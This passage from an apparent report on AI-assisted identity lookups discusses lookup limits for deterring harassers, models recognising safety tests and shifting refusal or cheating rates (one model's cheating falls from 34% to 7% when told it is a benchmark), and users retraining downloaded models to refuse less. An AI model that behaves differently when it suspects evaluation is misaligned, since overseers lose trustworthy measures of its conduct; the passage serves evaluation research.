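In the earlier example, the harasser would pay up to $100 for a correct name. Half the forum's members can be matched and the agent finds 45% of those, so 22.5% of queries produce a correct name. The harasser gives up once a query costs more than $22.50, so the limit has to add at least $20 to the agent's $2.50 cost per query. If each account allows ten lookups, replacing one has to cost at least $200. An account that needs only an email address costs almost nothing to replace, so the limit would have to be tied to something scarcer, such as a verified identity.

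Delay matters more than money for someone who can't get a second account. Searching for 400 forum members would cost $1,000, but at ten lookups a month it would take more than three years.

A limit on lookups should count the people searched for rather than messages, because an agent may run dozens of searches to build one profile. Insurers and newspapers running large investigations would need higher limits. A stalker needs only one lookup, so no workable limit would prevent stalking, and the model has to refuse to compile the target's address.

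### When a model suspects a test

Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes refusal scores harder to trust. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Chinese models showed almost no such awareness until recently but have nearly caught up with American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

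A refusal score could shift in either direction if the model notices signs of a test. A model that suspects a misuse test may refuse requests it would otherwise answer. A model that realises the target is an invented person may help because nobody can get hurt. The second problem is especially relevant to lookup tests that use a sealed web of fictional people.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave differently. Anthropic reported that suspicion had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. The effect may be larger in Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic found that suspicion of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed.

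In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured such changes for OpenAI by comparing how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

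Another experiment, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), seems to conflict with this. When peralice added a line saying that a task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. But the line revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at the benchmark's purpose, so the two results may be compatible. Neither experiment measured refusals, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

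An evaluator could run the same lookup requests three times, once without mentioning a test, once stating the test's true purpose and once stating a false one. If the refusal rate varies widely between runs, it is a poor guide to refusals in real use. The evaluator could also compare the results with how the system handles similar requests from customers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests, monitoring of deployed models and simulated deployment as separate sources of evidence, each with its own limitations. Volume limits are easier to test because a counter works the same way whether or not the model detects a test.

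### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards run on the developer's computers. Someone who downloads a model can use it without the developer's filters, account monitoring or volume limits, and can retrain it to refuse less. Fable 5.1 isn't available for download, but its scores give an idea of how much safeguards outside the model matter. It mishandled 5.33% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 0.47% with claude.ai's system prompt.

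For a downloadable model, the evaluator should therefore assume that a determined user can get past the refusals, and base the verdict on what the model can do without them. The evaluation also has to happen before release, because a developer can quickly tighten a hosted system but can't recall downloaded copies. Wen and Li's tests without web search showed that such models already have the ability. Sherman calls for address tests on a wider range of models, including those from Mistral and DeepSeek, which both release models for download.

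Safeguards on hosted models still protect some people. Running a capable model privately takes skill and either expensive hardware or rented computing, which restores some of the effort and expense that AI removed from lookups. Someone who is briefly angry may give up when a chatbot refuses, but someone who wants to identify all the anonymous members of a forum has good reason to set up a private system. That system still needs outside sources of information, so search services and people-search sites can limit bulk lookups regardless of the model used.
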